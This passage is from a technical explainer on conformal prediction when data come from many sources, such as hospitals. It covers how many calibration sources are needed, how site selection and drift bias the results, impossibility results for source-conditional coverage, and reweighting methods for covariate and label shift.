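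These experiments support choosing a method based on the number of sources, but they do not show at what number the better choice changes. The two datasets differed in the type of prediction and the model as well as the number of sources, and Duchi and colleagues did not vary the number of sources within either dataset. The 1,000 electrode tests reused the same 15 electrodes, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of electrodes.

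### One unusual source can widen every interval

Duchi and colleagues attribute much of the width to outlying sources, whose error quantiles are much higher than those of the other sources. When δ is small, the margin often comes from one of these outliers, but it applies to every new source, including ordinary ones.

Suppose one hospital in 20 is an outlier with very large errors. With ten calibration hospitals and δ = 0.1, the margin is the largest of the hospitals' quantiles, so a single outlier in the sample sets the width everywhere. The chance of drawing at least one is 40%. With 100 calibration hospitals, the margin is the 91st smallest quantile, and an outlier sets it only if the sample contains at least ten outliers. The chance of that is about 3%.

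The width varies a lot even without distinct outliers. In the hospital example with δ = 0.1 and many patients per hospital, the margin from nine hospitals is between about 2.5 and 3.8 days for the middle 80% of possible collections. With 99 hospitals, this range narrows to 2.8–3.1 days. The typical margin is about three days in both cases.

Dropping an unusual source after seeing its errors would narrow the intervals but break the guarantee, because the new source may be just as unusual. Duchi and colleagues instead rescale each source's errors, which requires some labelled observations from the new source.

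### When the sources also determine the rule

All these counts assume that the analyst uses the calibration sources only to choose one number, the threshold. The analyst needs more sources to choose the whole rule for building prediction sets, because a flexible rule can fit the known sources and fail on new ones.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* analyses this case with a version of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Here the dimension D is the size of the largest set of sources such that, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some rule in the class succeeds on every source in the first group and fails on every source in the second. If D is finite, the number of sources needed to estimate every rule's failure rate to within ε grows roughly as D/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many sources.

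For linear rules with two or more inputs, D is infinite unless the sources have something in common, so no number of sources can guarantee such estimates for every distribution of sources. D is finite if the inputs for each answer follow a normal distribution whose covariance is the same at every source, apart from a scaling factor. For a single answer, D is then at most the number of inputs plus one.

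*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies a similar problem for classifiers that give a single yes-or-no answer. It shows that a related quantity, the domain shattering dimension, determines how many randomly drawn sources a learner needs to do reasonably well on all of them. Conformal methods fix the score before calibration, so their coverage doesn't depend on these requirements, although a good model may still need many training sources.

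### Many small sources or a few large ones

An analyst who can collect data on 1,000 labelled patients has to decide how many hospitals to recruit. In the hospital example, the ±2.326-day interval has a true average coverage of 90%. The table shows how precisely different designs would measure that average.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Standard error of measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5.5 points |
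| 5 | No limit | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

With five hospitals, even unlimited patients would reduce the standard error by only 0.1 points. Spreading the same 1,000 patients over 20 hospitals would nearly halve it. This advantage would shrink if the hospitals differed less and disappear if they did not differ at all.

Very small sources have drawbacks. A method that guarantees (α, δ)-coverage needs at least nine patients per hospital when α is 0.1, and with nine or ten the error quantile is the largest error at that hospital. Source sizes must also be exchangeable, so an analyst who calibrates on clinics with ten patients each cannot apply the guarantee directly to a hospital with thousands. Recruiting a hospital also usually has a fixed cost, while adding a patient at a participating hospital may cost little.

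*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) argues that the number of observations needed from each source depends on the number of sources, but it concerns learning rather than calibration and includes no experiments. Dunn and colleagues ran simulations that bear more directly on calibration. They found little benefit from more than 40 observations per source, or more than 20 in a version with inputs, so an analyst who already has that many should generally spend the rest of the budget on new sources.

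## What if the new source is unlike the ones already seen?

All the coverage guarantees so far assume that the new source comes from the same population as the known ones. If it doesn't, coverage can fall to any level, even zero. The analyst cannot tell from the known sources that this will happen, because they contain no information about sources outside their population.

### Sources collected for convenience

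Developers usually get data from whoever agrees to share it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) measured the effect of such selection in an American energy-saving programme. The company Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and utilities tested the reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used household data from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101. The prediction was too high by about 0.5 percentage points, a large error given that the same data implied nationwide savings of about 1.7%.

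The early sites were unusual in ways that affected the result. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with heavy users, who had more to save. Adjusting for household characteristics did not remove the error, and Allcott warns that even all 111 trials may not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

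Hospitals that take part in research are unusual too. Of 4,653 American hospitals in Allcott's data, 1,722 had hosted at least one drug trial. These were larger and more urban than the others, and fewer of their patients died of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Intervals calibrated only at such hospitals could easily be too narrow elsewhere. But selection can also favour sites with smaller effects. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites a federal reading programme that had a smaller average effect in hand-picked school districts than in all the districts it funded.

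One remedy from programme evaluation is to divide the eligible sites into strata, such as urban and rural, and draw sites at random from each. If a site declines, another from the same stratum replaces it. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes choosing sites to limit the worst-case error from threats that researchers specify in advance. Both approaches require informative data on the sites before the study begins.

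### Drift and targets chosen because they differ

Even a familiar hospital can become a new source as treatments, record-keeping and patients change. *Validation is not enough* points out that validation estimates performance under conditions like those of the evaluation data, and that these conditions rarely last in clinical use. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was about 6 percentage points in cross-validation and 35 points on patients from 2024. The model had only 210 training cases, so overfitting may explain part of the increase. An analyst can check for drift by leaving out the most recent sources together, instead of one source at a time regardless of date.

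Sometimes people choose a target because it differs from the known sources. *From Local to Global* (2019) recommends that researchers who want to learn how effects vary pick the sites least like earlier ones, and notes that existing evidence predicts poorly there. Similarly, promoters of medical AI often recommend it for places that lack specialists. But among 164 studies of mature medical AI models in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, 95.1% drew their patients from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none from low-income countries.

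*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm that detected 87% of diabetic eye disease cases in validation. In public clinics in northern India, it detected 60–80% of cases and correctly cleared as few as 14% of healthy patients. Cameras that produced poorer images caused part of the gap.

A policy change also deliberately makes the target different from earlier sources, so data from before the change are not exchangeable with data from after it. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating each before-and-after pair as a source. If several regions have already changed their policy, each supplies one pair, and the next region's pair may be exchangeable with those.

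### Sources that count as fewer than they seem

Datasets with different names can contain the same cases. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal scans and found that 51% of the cases came from earlier collections. One collection, CT-ORG, took 94% of its cases from another, LiTS, and a third collection took all of its cases from LiTS. These three collections amount to little more than one source. Bacterial samples can overlap through shared ancestry, and *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* warns that a model can look better than it is when closely related strains appear in both the training and test data.

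Shared equipment can have the same effect even when sources share no cases. In brain imaging, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) attributes differences between sites partly to scanner magnet strength and manufacturer-specific settings.

Suppose the hospital offsets in the earlier example come entirely from the make of some equipment, the inputs identify the make, and several hospitals use each make. When the analyst leaves out one hospital, the model still learns its offset from the others with the same make. The leave-one-source-out errors then contain only patient noise, and the interval is ±1.645 days, as with pooled calibration. Coverage stays at 90% if new hospitals use the same mix of makes as the known ones, but it averages 75.5% at hospitals with an unfamiliar make. When a new hospital has an unfamiliar make, the analyst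 should therefore leave out one make at a time instead of one hospital.

Andrews and colleagues faced this choice with data on how people value lotteries. Their 44 groups of subjects came from 14 papers, and one paper supplied 30 of the groups. If the next group will come from a new paper, the number of sources is closer to 14 than to 44. Hierarchical conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration sources to give a finite interval at the 95% level, so 14 are too few. Andrews and colleagues repeated their own analysis with papers as the sources and got qualitatively similar results.

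### A sensitivity calculation

Suppose a share ε of deployments comes from another population about which nothing is known. Coverage is at least 1 − α in the remaining deployments and could be zero in these, so overall

**coverage ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α)**

If ε and α are both 0.1, guaranteed coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. An analyst can guarantee 90% overall by raising the target for the known population to 0.9/(1 − ε), but only if ε is at most 0.1, because above that the target would exceed 100%.

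| Share from another population | Guaranteed coverage with a 90% target | Target needed to guarantee 90% | Calibration sources needed for that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 2% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 12 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.7% | 18 |
| 8% | 82.8% | 97.8% | 45 |
| 10% | 81% | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column gives the minimum needed for hierarchical conformal prediction to give a finite interval. Once ε reaches α, the unknown deployments alone could account for all the misses allowed.

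The calculation assumes the worst case, which is zero coverage in the other population. If coverage there were 60%, overall coverage would be 87%. The value of ε has to come from knowledge of where the model will be used, because it cannot be estimated from the data. A company that expects two of its next twenty customers to be abroad might set ε at 10%.

Contaminated calibration data do much less harm than calibration data that lack a population present in use. Suppose a fraction ε of the calibration observations come from elsewhere and the new one does not. For split conformal prediction with a target miss rate of α, Barber and colleagues show that the actual miss rate is at most α/(1 − ε). If both are 10%, the worst case is that every miss falls on the uncontaminated 90% of the data, which raises the miss rate there from 10% to 11.1%. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*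 (2024) notes that if the calibration and test data contain the same mixture, coverage over the mixture remains at least 1 − α.

Andrews and colleagues make the milder assumption that the new source comes from a different population, but that the probability densities of the two populations differ by at most a factor of Γ for any possible source. Under this assumption, they put an upper limit on a model's average error at a new source. With 44 known sources, one of them used for training, and the limit set at the 95th percentile of the observed errors, the limit is guaranteed to hold with at least 90.8% probability when the populations are the same. With Γ = 2, the guaranteed probability falls to 85.1%, even though the limit is now the highest 95th percentile that any allowed reweighting of the known sources could produce.

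### Why no method works for every possible target

Suppose hospitals A and B admit the same kinds of patients, but every patient stays 3 days at A and 30 days at B. Until one of them reports actual stays, an analyst has the same information about both, so any method returns the same intervals with the same probabilities for each hospital.

- For 90% coverage at A, the interval can leave out 3 days at most 10% of the time.
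- For 90% coverage at B, it can leave out 30 days at most 10% of the time.
- The interval must therefore contain both values, and everything between them, at least 80% of the time.

Allowing for more possible hospitals makes this worse. Suppose that for every length of stay from 1 to 365 days, there could be a hospital where all patients stay exactly that long. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at all of them has to include each value at least 90% of the time, so its prediction sets contain at least 328 of the 365 values on average. An analyst could get the same coverage and average size without any patient data, by listing every possible stay 90% of the time and none otherwise. If stays had no upper limit, the average size would be infinite.

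More data from the known hospitals would not help, because it would be equally compatible with A and B. More generally, Hore and colleagues point out that informative prediction sets cannot generally be valid for every target without assumptions linking the sources to the target. Knowing the new source's inputs is not enough either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for coverage within each class of answers. It uses two targets with identical inputs and shows that sets valid for one must include needless answers for the other.

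Ruling out concept shift, so that the answer depends on the input in the same way everywhere, removes the conflict between A and B but not every difficulty. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that, in this setting with continuous data, no method can guarantee finite-sample coverage with sets of finite size if the analyst knows neither how the answer depends on the input nor how the inputs have shifted. Such a method could be turned into a useful test of whether two variables are independent given a third, and an earlier theorem rules out any such test without further assumptions.

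Methods that protect against a limited family of shifts avoid these results by excluding most target distributions. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, allows all scores to move slightly but only a fixed share of them to move far.

### Coverage at one particular source

Even when the new source comes from the same population, users may want a guarantee for that source instead of an average over possible sources. Duchi and colleagues call this source-conditional coverage, which requires (α, δ)-coverage at each possible source separately. The method may use the identity of the source.

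They prove that this is essentially impossible under the following conditions:

- Sources are independent draws from one population, and so are the observations within each source.
- The answers are numbers, and the guarantee must hold whatever their distribution.
- No single source has an appreciable probability.
- The width of the interval is the same for every input within a source, although it can differ between sources.

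If each individual source has probability zero, the interval is infinitely wide with probability at least 1 − δ at almost every source. For δ = 0.1, that probability is at least 90%.

A register of 1,000 equally likely hospitals, ten of them with known data, illustrates the proof. Any given hospital has about a 1% chance of being among the ten. In a hypothetical second world, only that hospital is different, and its lengths of stay are spread evenly over an enormous range. If the range is large enough, any finite interval misses nearly every patient there. To keep its guarantee in the second world, the method has to return an infinite interval at least 90% of the time. The known data are the same in both worlds about 99% of the time, so the method must also return an infinite interval at least about 89% of the time in the real world.

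The condition on probabilities is essential. If a company will only ever use its model at the same five hospitals, it can collect data from each and calibrate separately. Duchi and colleagues assume constant width to simplify the theorem and its proof. The usual leave-one-source-out interval, f(x) ± q, has constant width, and because that width is finite, it cannot guarantee coverage at each particular source.

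### Coverage weighted by known features

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for achievable guarantees between an average over everyone and a promise to each individual. Duchi and colleagues propose a compromise of this kind for sources. It uses features V that the analyst knows for every source, such as a hospital's size or whether it is rural:

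1. Fix the model using separate data, and choose a family of functions of V.
2. For each calibration source, find the smallest threshold that covers more than a fraction 1 − α of its observations.
3. Try a value for the new source's unknown threshold, and fit a function from the family to all the thresholds by quantile regression, which here estimates their 1 − δ quantile given V.
4. Repeat with other values, and use the largest one that is still compatible with lying on or below the fitted function.

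Call a source adequately covered if its prediction sets contain more than a fraction 1 − α of its answers. If the fit has no penalty for complexity, then for every non-negative function w in the family,

**E[w(V) · 1{the new source is adequately covered}] ≥ (1 − δ) · E[w(V)]**

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 for rural hospitals and 0 for others, this means that a new rural hospital gets adequate coverage with probability at least 1 − δ. More generally, the guarantee holds in a population where the frequency of each kind of source is multiplied by w(V). An analyst whose known hospitals are 20% rural can therefore make a valid promise to customers who are 60% rural, as long as the rural hospitals in the two groups are otherwise alike.

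The method still requires the known and new sources to be exchangeable before weighting, and it protects only against differences that the chosen features capture. It also needs enough sources of each kind. With separate rural and urban groups and δ = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration hospitals for a finite threshold. A group that contained only the new hospital would have no calibration hospitals, so its interval would be infinite. A complexity penalty allows richer families of functions, but it adds an error term to the guarantee.

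### When average coverage is enough

Average coverage is still useful despite these impossibility results, and Duchi and colleagues accept that it may be satisfactory for many applications. It suits decisions whose consequences add up across many sources. A health ministry that plans beds for a whole country can offset errors at one hospital against those at another. A manufacturer can use average coverage to estimate how many wrong predictions to expect across all the hospitals it supplies, if it weights each one by its number of patients.

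Averages can also help in choosing a model. In their lottery data, Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted to that group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for a standard economic model, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. Someone who expects to work with many similar groups has good reason to prefer the economic model, even though the random forest predicted slightly better within most groups.

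However, the choice can depend on how the average weights the sources. You and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for two patient groups. The separate thresholds reduced a tree-based model's deviation in the worse group by 0.5 percentage points when patients were pooled, but increased it by 0.2 points when each hospital had the same weight in both groups. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the researchers also construct populations in which the ranking of two methods reverses without any sampling error.

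If a hospital knows nothing relevant about how it differs from the others, 90% is a reasonable probability that the interval for its next patient will contain the true value. That figure is a poor basis for a safety decision affecting thousands of patients there, because coverage at one hospital can be far lower, as with the 63% at an offset of 2 days in the earlier example. If the hospital knows that its patients or equipment are unusual, the 90% average doesn't apply even to its next patient. Average coverage is also not enough for a regulator that requires every hospital to meet a minimum standard.

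## Can reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

Reweighting can restore average coverage if the new source differs from the calibration data only in its inputs, and if the calibration data contain enough inputs of every kind found in the new source. The analyst needs inputs from the new source to compute the weights, but not their answers.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, let each calibration score count in proportion to how much more common its input is at the new source. Let p(x) be the density of input x in the calibration data and q(x) its density at the new source. The likelihood ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For a new input x and n calibration observations, the method gives the i-th score the weight

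**w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))**

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a hypothetical score of infinity, as in the earlier weighted methods. The threshold is again the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores. Multiplying every w by the same constant leaves the normalized weights unchanged, so the analyst needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

Suppose a model that predicts the length of hospital stays has 100 calibration patients, 80 younger and 20 older, and a new hospital has equal numbers of each. The younger patients' errors are 0.05, 0.10, …, 4.00 days, and the older patients' errors are 0.4, 0.8, …, 8.0 days.

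| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calibration patients | 80% | 20% |
| Share at the new hospital | 50% | 50% |
| w for each patient | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Total for the group | 50 | 50 |

Without weights, the threshold for a 90% target is the 91st smallest error, 4.4 days. It covers all younger patients and 55% of older ones, so coverage is 91% at the old hospitals but only 77.5% at the new one. With weights, the total weight for a new older patient is 102.5, including the patient's own 2.5, and the errors up to the threshold must account for 90% of that, or 92.25. The younger patients contribute 50, so the threshold must also include 17 of the 20 older patients, which raises it to 6.8 days. A new younger patient gets the same threshold. Coverage at the new hospital rises to 92.5%, and with unlimited data it would be 90%. The 92.5% is still an average, since the intervals cover every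 younger patient but only 85% of older ones.

The proof imagines that someone shows us all n + 1 observations, including the new one, without telling us which is new.

- If the observations are independent, the joint density of the arrangement in which observation i is the new one equals the product of all n + 1 calibration densities, multiplied by w(xᵢ).
- The product is the same for every arrangement, so the probability that observation i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 ratios.
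- The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list of scores, and it is at most the weighted 1 − α quantile of that list with probability at least 1 − α.
- The actual method replaces the new score with infinity, which can only raise the threshold.

If all the ratios are equal, this becomes the rank argument for ordinary split conformal prediction. The first step assumes pure covariate shift, which means that the answer depends on the input in the same way at both places. Without that assumption, the ratio would have to compare the joint densities of input and answer instead of the input densities alone.

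Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and drew a shifted test set from the rest by favouring certain inputs. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test data and 82.2% of shifted data. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%. These conditions favoured the method, because the researchers created the shift themselves and kept the relationship between inputs and answers unchanged.

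### Estimating the weights with a classifier

In practice nobody knows the true ratio, so people usually estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish new-source inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability g(x) of coming from the new source, then by Bayes' rule the odds g(x)/(1 − g(x)) are proportional to w(x). An input with a probability of 75% has odds of 3, and one with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, so the first counts twelve times as much. *KMM-CP* (2026) instead uses kernel mean matching, which picks weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones on average. The paper also notes that the coverage guarantee is exact only when the weights are known.

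In the wing data, weights from logistic regression and from a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage because the researchers built the shift in exactly the form it assumes. The random forest sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the new source, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

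The weights are easier to estimate when the shift comes through a single known variable. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that will not disclose which patients have a sensitive characteristic but will disclose the proportion who do. If the other inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the characteristic, and likewise among patients without it, this proportion is enough to compute all the weights.

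Errors in the weights reduce coverage by a limited amount. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that if ŵ is the estimated ratio, fixed before calibration, then

**coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|**

where the average is over calibration inputs. Suppose the analyst in the example thinks that 40% of the new hospital's patients are older, when in fact 50% are. The estimated ratios are 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, and the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold would be 6 days and coverage 87.5%, so the actual loss is only 2.5 points. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, explains why the bound is often loose. Only errors in the weights that go along with differences in the scores affect coverage.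 If a classifier misjudges how many patients at the new hospital are left-handed, and left-handed patients have the same errors as everyone else, no harm follows.

An accurate model can also preserve coverage when the weights are wrong. Lei and Candès use a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the answer, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score measures how far the true answer falls outside that range. If the predicted quantiles are right at every input, the range already covers 90% of answers at each input, and calibration barely changes it, whatever the weights. With large samples, coverage approaches the target if either the weights or the quantiles are accurate.

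### Uneven weights leave less data

When a few observations carry most of the weight, the threshold depends on those few. A common formula for the effective sample size is

**n̂ = (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²)**

| Older patients at the new hospital | w, younger | w, older | Effective size of 100 calibration patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 64 |
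| 90% | 0.125 | 4.5 | 25 |

In the wing data, coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration points, where n̂ is the effective sample size after weighting. Coverage then varied almost as much as it had with weights, so the smaller effective sample accounted for the extra variation.

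The formula can overstate how much calibration data effectively remain because it does not use the scores. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of the target population. Its members have a ratio of about 21, and everyone else has a ratio of about 0.99. By the formula, 83% of the calibration data effectively remain. But if the model's largest errors fall on this subgroup, coverage with a 95% target varies as if only about a fifth of the data remained. This could realistically happen because a model tends to do badly on people it has rarely seen.

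Pournaderi also gives a way to protect the hospital that has only one calibration set, by raising the target level before taking the weighted quantile. If no ratio exceeds 4, the simplest version of this correction needs 9,600 calibration observations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the resulting sets cover 95% of cases. With fewer observations, the raised level is 100% or more and the set contains every possible answer. A sharper version needs 1,100 observations.

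Inputs that are very rare in the calibration data can also produce infinite intervals. At a 90% target, this happens whenever the new input's ratio is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration ratios. If one of 100 calibration patients is over 90 years old, but 15% of the new hospital's patients are, each new patient over 90 has a ratio of 15. The calibration ratios add up to about 100, so each of these patients gets an infinite interval.

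### Label shift

Under label shift, such as when a disease becomes more common, weighting by the ratio of input densities is wrong because the probability of disease given the symptoms has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting strategy for covariate shift and label shift, but with a different likelihood ratio for each. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each score by q(y)/p(y), the frequency of its answer y at the new source divided by that answer's frequency in the calibration data. The new patient's answer is unknown, so the method tries each candidate answer with that answer's ratio, and the threshold can differ between candidates. If the ratios are known, coverage is at least 1 − α.

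Estimating the frequencies doesn't require answers from the new source. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who die and 10% of survivors, and it flags 24% of patients at a new hospital. If the death rate there is r, then 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.24, so r is 20%. If the death rate was 10% in the calibration data, the ratio of new to old frequency is 2 for "dies" and about 0.89 for "survives."

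Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a problem with three classes whose frequencies changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target, but reweighting met it with either true or estimated weights. On wine quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) accounts for estimation error by using confidence intervals for the weights.

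### Weighting whole sources

With several sources, the analyst can also choose how much to rely on each one. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for a hospital or region where some patients' outcomes are missing. They want intervals for those patients, and they borrow data from other sites that may follow a different relation of answer to input. Their method has four steps:

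1. Estimate the threshold from the target site's own patients with recorded outcomes. Give more weight to patients who resemble those with missing outcomes.
2. Estimate the same threshold again from each other site, weighting its patients by how closely their inputs resemble those of the target patients with missing outcomes.
3. Measure how far each site's threshold lies from the target's own.
4. Average the thresholds, with weights that favour precise estimates and penalise sites whose thresholds disagree with the target's.

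The first step treats missing outcomes as a covariate shift within one site. If a quarter of the patients of a certain kind have missing outcomes, the weight for that kind is 0.25/0.75, or one third. This assumes that patients with missing outcomes do not differ systematically from other patients with the same recorded inputs. Both estimates combine the weights with a model of how scores depend on inputs, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in either the weights or the model.

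Sites do not have to share individual records. Each can compute its own threshold, and comparing inputs requires only summary statistics under suitable models. For example, exponential tilting assumes that the log density ratio is linear in the inputs, so the averages of the target's inputs can be enough.

Coverage approaches the desired level as the samples grow, provided that the method gives weight only to sites where outcomes depend on inputs in the same way as at the target site. The method has no finite-sample guarantee. It also needs some recorded outcomes from the target site, so it cannot be used at a hospital that has none.

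Liu and colleagues tested it in simulations with one target site and four others. In the most extreme concept shift, they added 20 to every outcome at the other four sites. The results below are for absolute errors and a 90% target, with 1,000 patients per site, the same distribution of inputs everywhere and constant noise. The best possible interval has a width of 3.29.

| Method | Coverage (SD, in points) | Average width |
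|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen from the data | 89.9% (1.8) | 3.30 |
| Equal weight for each site's threshold | 90.0% (1.9) | 3.31 |
| Target site only | 90.1% (2.3) | 3.32 |
| All patients pooled | 100% (0) | 31.95 |

Pooling was clearly a mistake here, but the table is weaker evidence for the choice of weights, because equal weights did just as well even though every borrowed site had the shift. The sites' thresholds must therefore have been similar, perhaps because a model fitted at each site learns a constant shift and leaves errors of the usual size. A harder test would also change the spread of the errors. Borrowing made coverage modestly more stable than using the target site alone.

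The researchers also applied the method to 3,457 heart operations on children, 752 of them without a recorded length of stay, and treated four American regions as sites. For one patient in the South, the method's 80% interval was over 30 days narrower than the one based on that region alone. Nobody can check whether the intervals for patients with missing stays were right, so this example shows only that the method can produce narrower intervals.

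### Calibrating on the nearest source

Hore and colleagues choose a different source for each new input, and they need neither answers nor a sample of inputs from the target. They assume that the answer depends on the input in the same way everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide each source's data into a training part and a calibration part, and train a separate model and score on each source.
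2. Move the new input x a small random distance, for example to a random point x̃ within a distance h.
3. For each source, find the share of its training inputs that lie within h of x̃, and choose the source with the largest share.
4. Take that source's calibration observations within h of x̃, and run ordinary split conformal prediction on them.
5. Return every answer whose score under that source's model is no higher than the threshold.

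A smoother version adds normally distributed noise to x and gives nearby observations more weight than distant ones.

Suppose first that x comes from the chosen source. The random step is equally likely to move any input within h of x̃ to x̃, and it cannot move an input there from further away. Given x̃, the likelihood ratio is therefore constant within h of x̃ and zero outside, so weighted conformal prediction can use exact weights without estimating them. Coverage is at least 1 − α even when averaged only over cases with the same x̃. At a 90% target, the interval is infinite if fewer than nine calibration observations lie within h of x̃.

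If x comes from a new source, the ratio is no longer exactly constant, and the loss of coverage depends on how well the known sources together represent the new source's inputs. Hore and colleagues describe this with an envelope distribution. Its density at each input is the highest density that any of the K sources has there, divided by a constant B that makes the result a probability distribution. If one source has 80% younger patients and another has 30%, the highest values are 80% for younger patients and 70% for older ones, so B is 1.5 and the envelope has about 53% younger and 47% older patients. B ranges from 1, when all sources have the same input distribution, to K, when none of them overlap.

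The new source's inputs do not have to be a mixture of the known sources' inputs. They only have to lie where the envelope has positive density. For the version with a fixed distance h,

**coverage ≥ 1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh(1 + 2G/B) − P(no source has more than a share τ of its inputs within h of x̃)**

Here n is the size of the smallest training part, L limits how quickly the source and target densities can change relative to the envelope, and G is the largest ratio of the target density to the envelope density. The share τ is 2√(2 log(2Kn)/n). A smaller h reduces the third term but increases the last one.

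The bound is hard to use at realistic sample sizes. With five sources and 5,000 training observations in each, τ is about 13%, so x̃ counts as a loss unless some source has more than 13% of its inputs within h of it. With more than a few input variables, a neighbourhood that large is hardly local, and the third term is likely to be large. Even with 100,000 observations per source, τ is about 3%.

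In simulations, coverage stayed close to the intended 90%, which was better than the bound suggested. The simulations used five input variables and ten sources with 5,000 observations each, and the target distribution could lie outside any mixture of the sources. Two alternatives that combined results from all the sources, instead of choosing one, had nearly 100% coverage but much longer intervals. Under large shifts, coverage stayed closer to 90% when the sources differed more from each other, because some source usually had observations near each new data point.

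The tests on real data were easier because the test data came from the same sources as the calibration data. In the satellite images described earlier, the median prediction set contained about 7 of the 62 land uses. In three rounds of an American survey of healthcare use, with white and non-white respondents as the two sources, overall coverage was between 89.4% and 89.8%. It was slightly above 88% for white respondents and between 90% and 91% for non-white respondents. Hore and colleagues did not hold out any region or group, so the evidence that the method works on a new source comes only from simulations in which concept shift was impossible.

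### What weights cannot repair

Weights based on inputs cannot correct for a difference that does not appear in the inputs. In the earlier example with hospital offsets, suppose a new hospital has an offset of 2 days but the same mix of patients as the known hospitals. Every ratio is 1, so weighting leaves the pooled interval unchanged, and coverage stays at 36%.

Weights can also make coverage worse. In the example with 80 younger and 20 older calibration patients, if only 5% of a new hospital's patients are older, the weights lower the threshold from 4.4 to 3.75 days. If a different treatment protocol at that hospital also spreads younger patients' errors evenly up to 5 days instead of 4, coverage is about 86% without weights and 74% with them.

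An analyst can sometimes turn concept shift into covariate shift by recording more inputs. If hospitals differ because of their monitoring equipment, adding the make of the equipment as an input may leave the relation between inputs and answer the same at every hospital. But each added input makes overlap less likely, and a hospital that uses a make absent from the calibration data has no comparable patients there. In the extreme case, adding the hospital's name as an input removes all concept shift between hospitals, but leaves a new hospital with no overlap with the calibration data.

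Where no source has comparable inputs, the true ratio is infinite and so is the interval. Lei and Candès point out that the coverage guarantee therefore still holds, though such an interval is useless. Estimated weights can hide this problem, because a classifier whose probabilities never exceed 0.99 can't give odds above 99. With enough calibration data, the interval is then finite even for an input unlike any the model was trained on.

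### Using left-out sources to test the weights

An analyst can look for these failures before using the model on a new source by adding weights to the nested test described earlier. In each round, the analyst estimates the weights from the left-out source's inputs alone, then measures coverage on that source with and without the weights. Comparing the weighted calibration inputs with the left-out inputs, for example by their averages, also helps.

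| Result on the left-out source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Coverage is wrong without weights and right with them | The source differs mainly in its recorded inputs |
| The inputs match after weighting, but coverage is still wrong | Concept shift |
| The inputs do not match after weighting | Poor estimates of the weights, or too little overlap |
| The effective sample is tiny, or many intervals are infinite | The source has inputs that the others lack |

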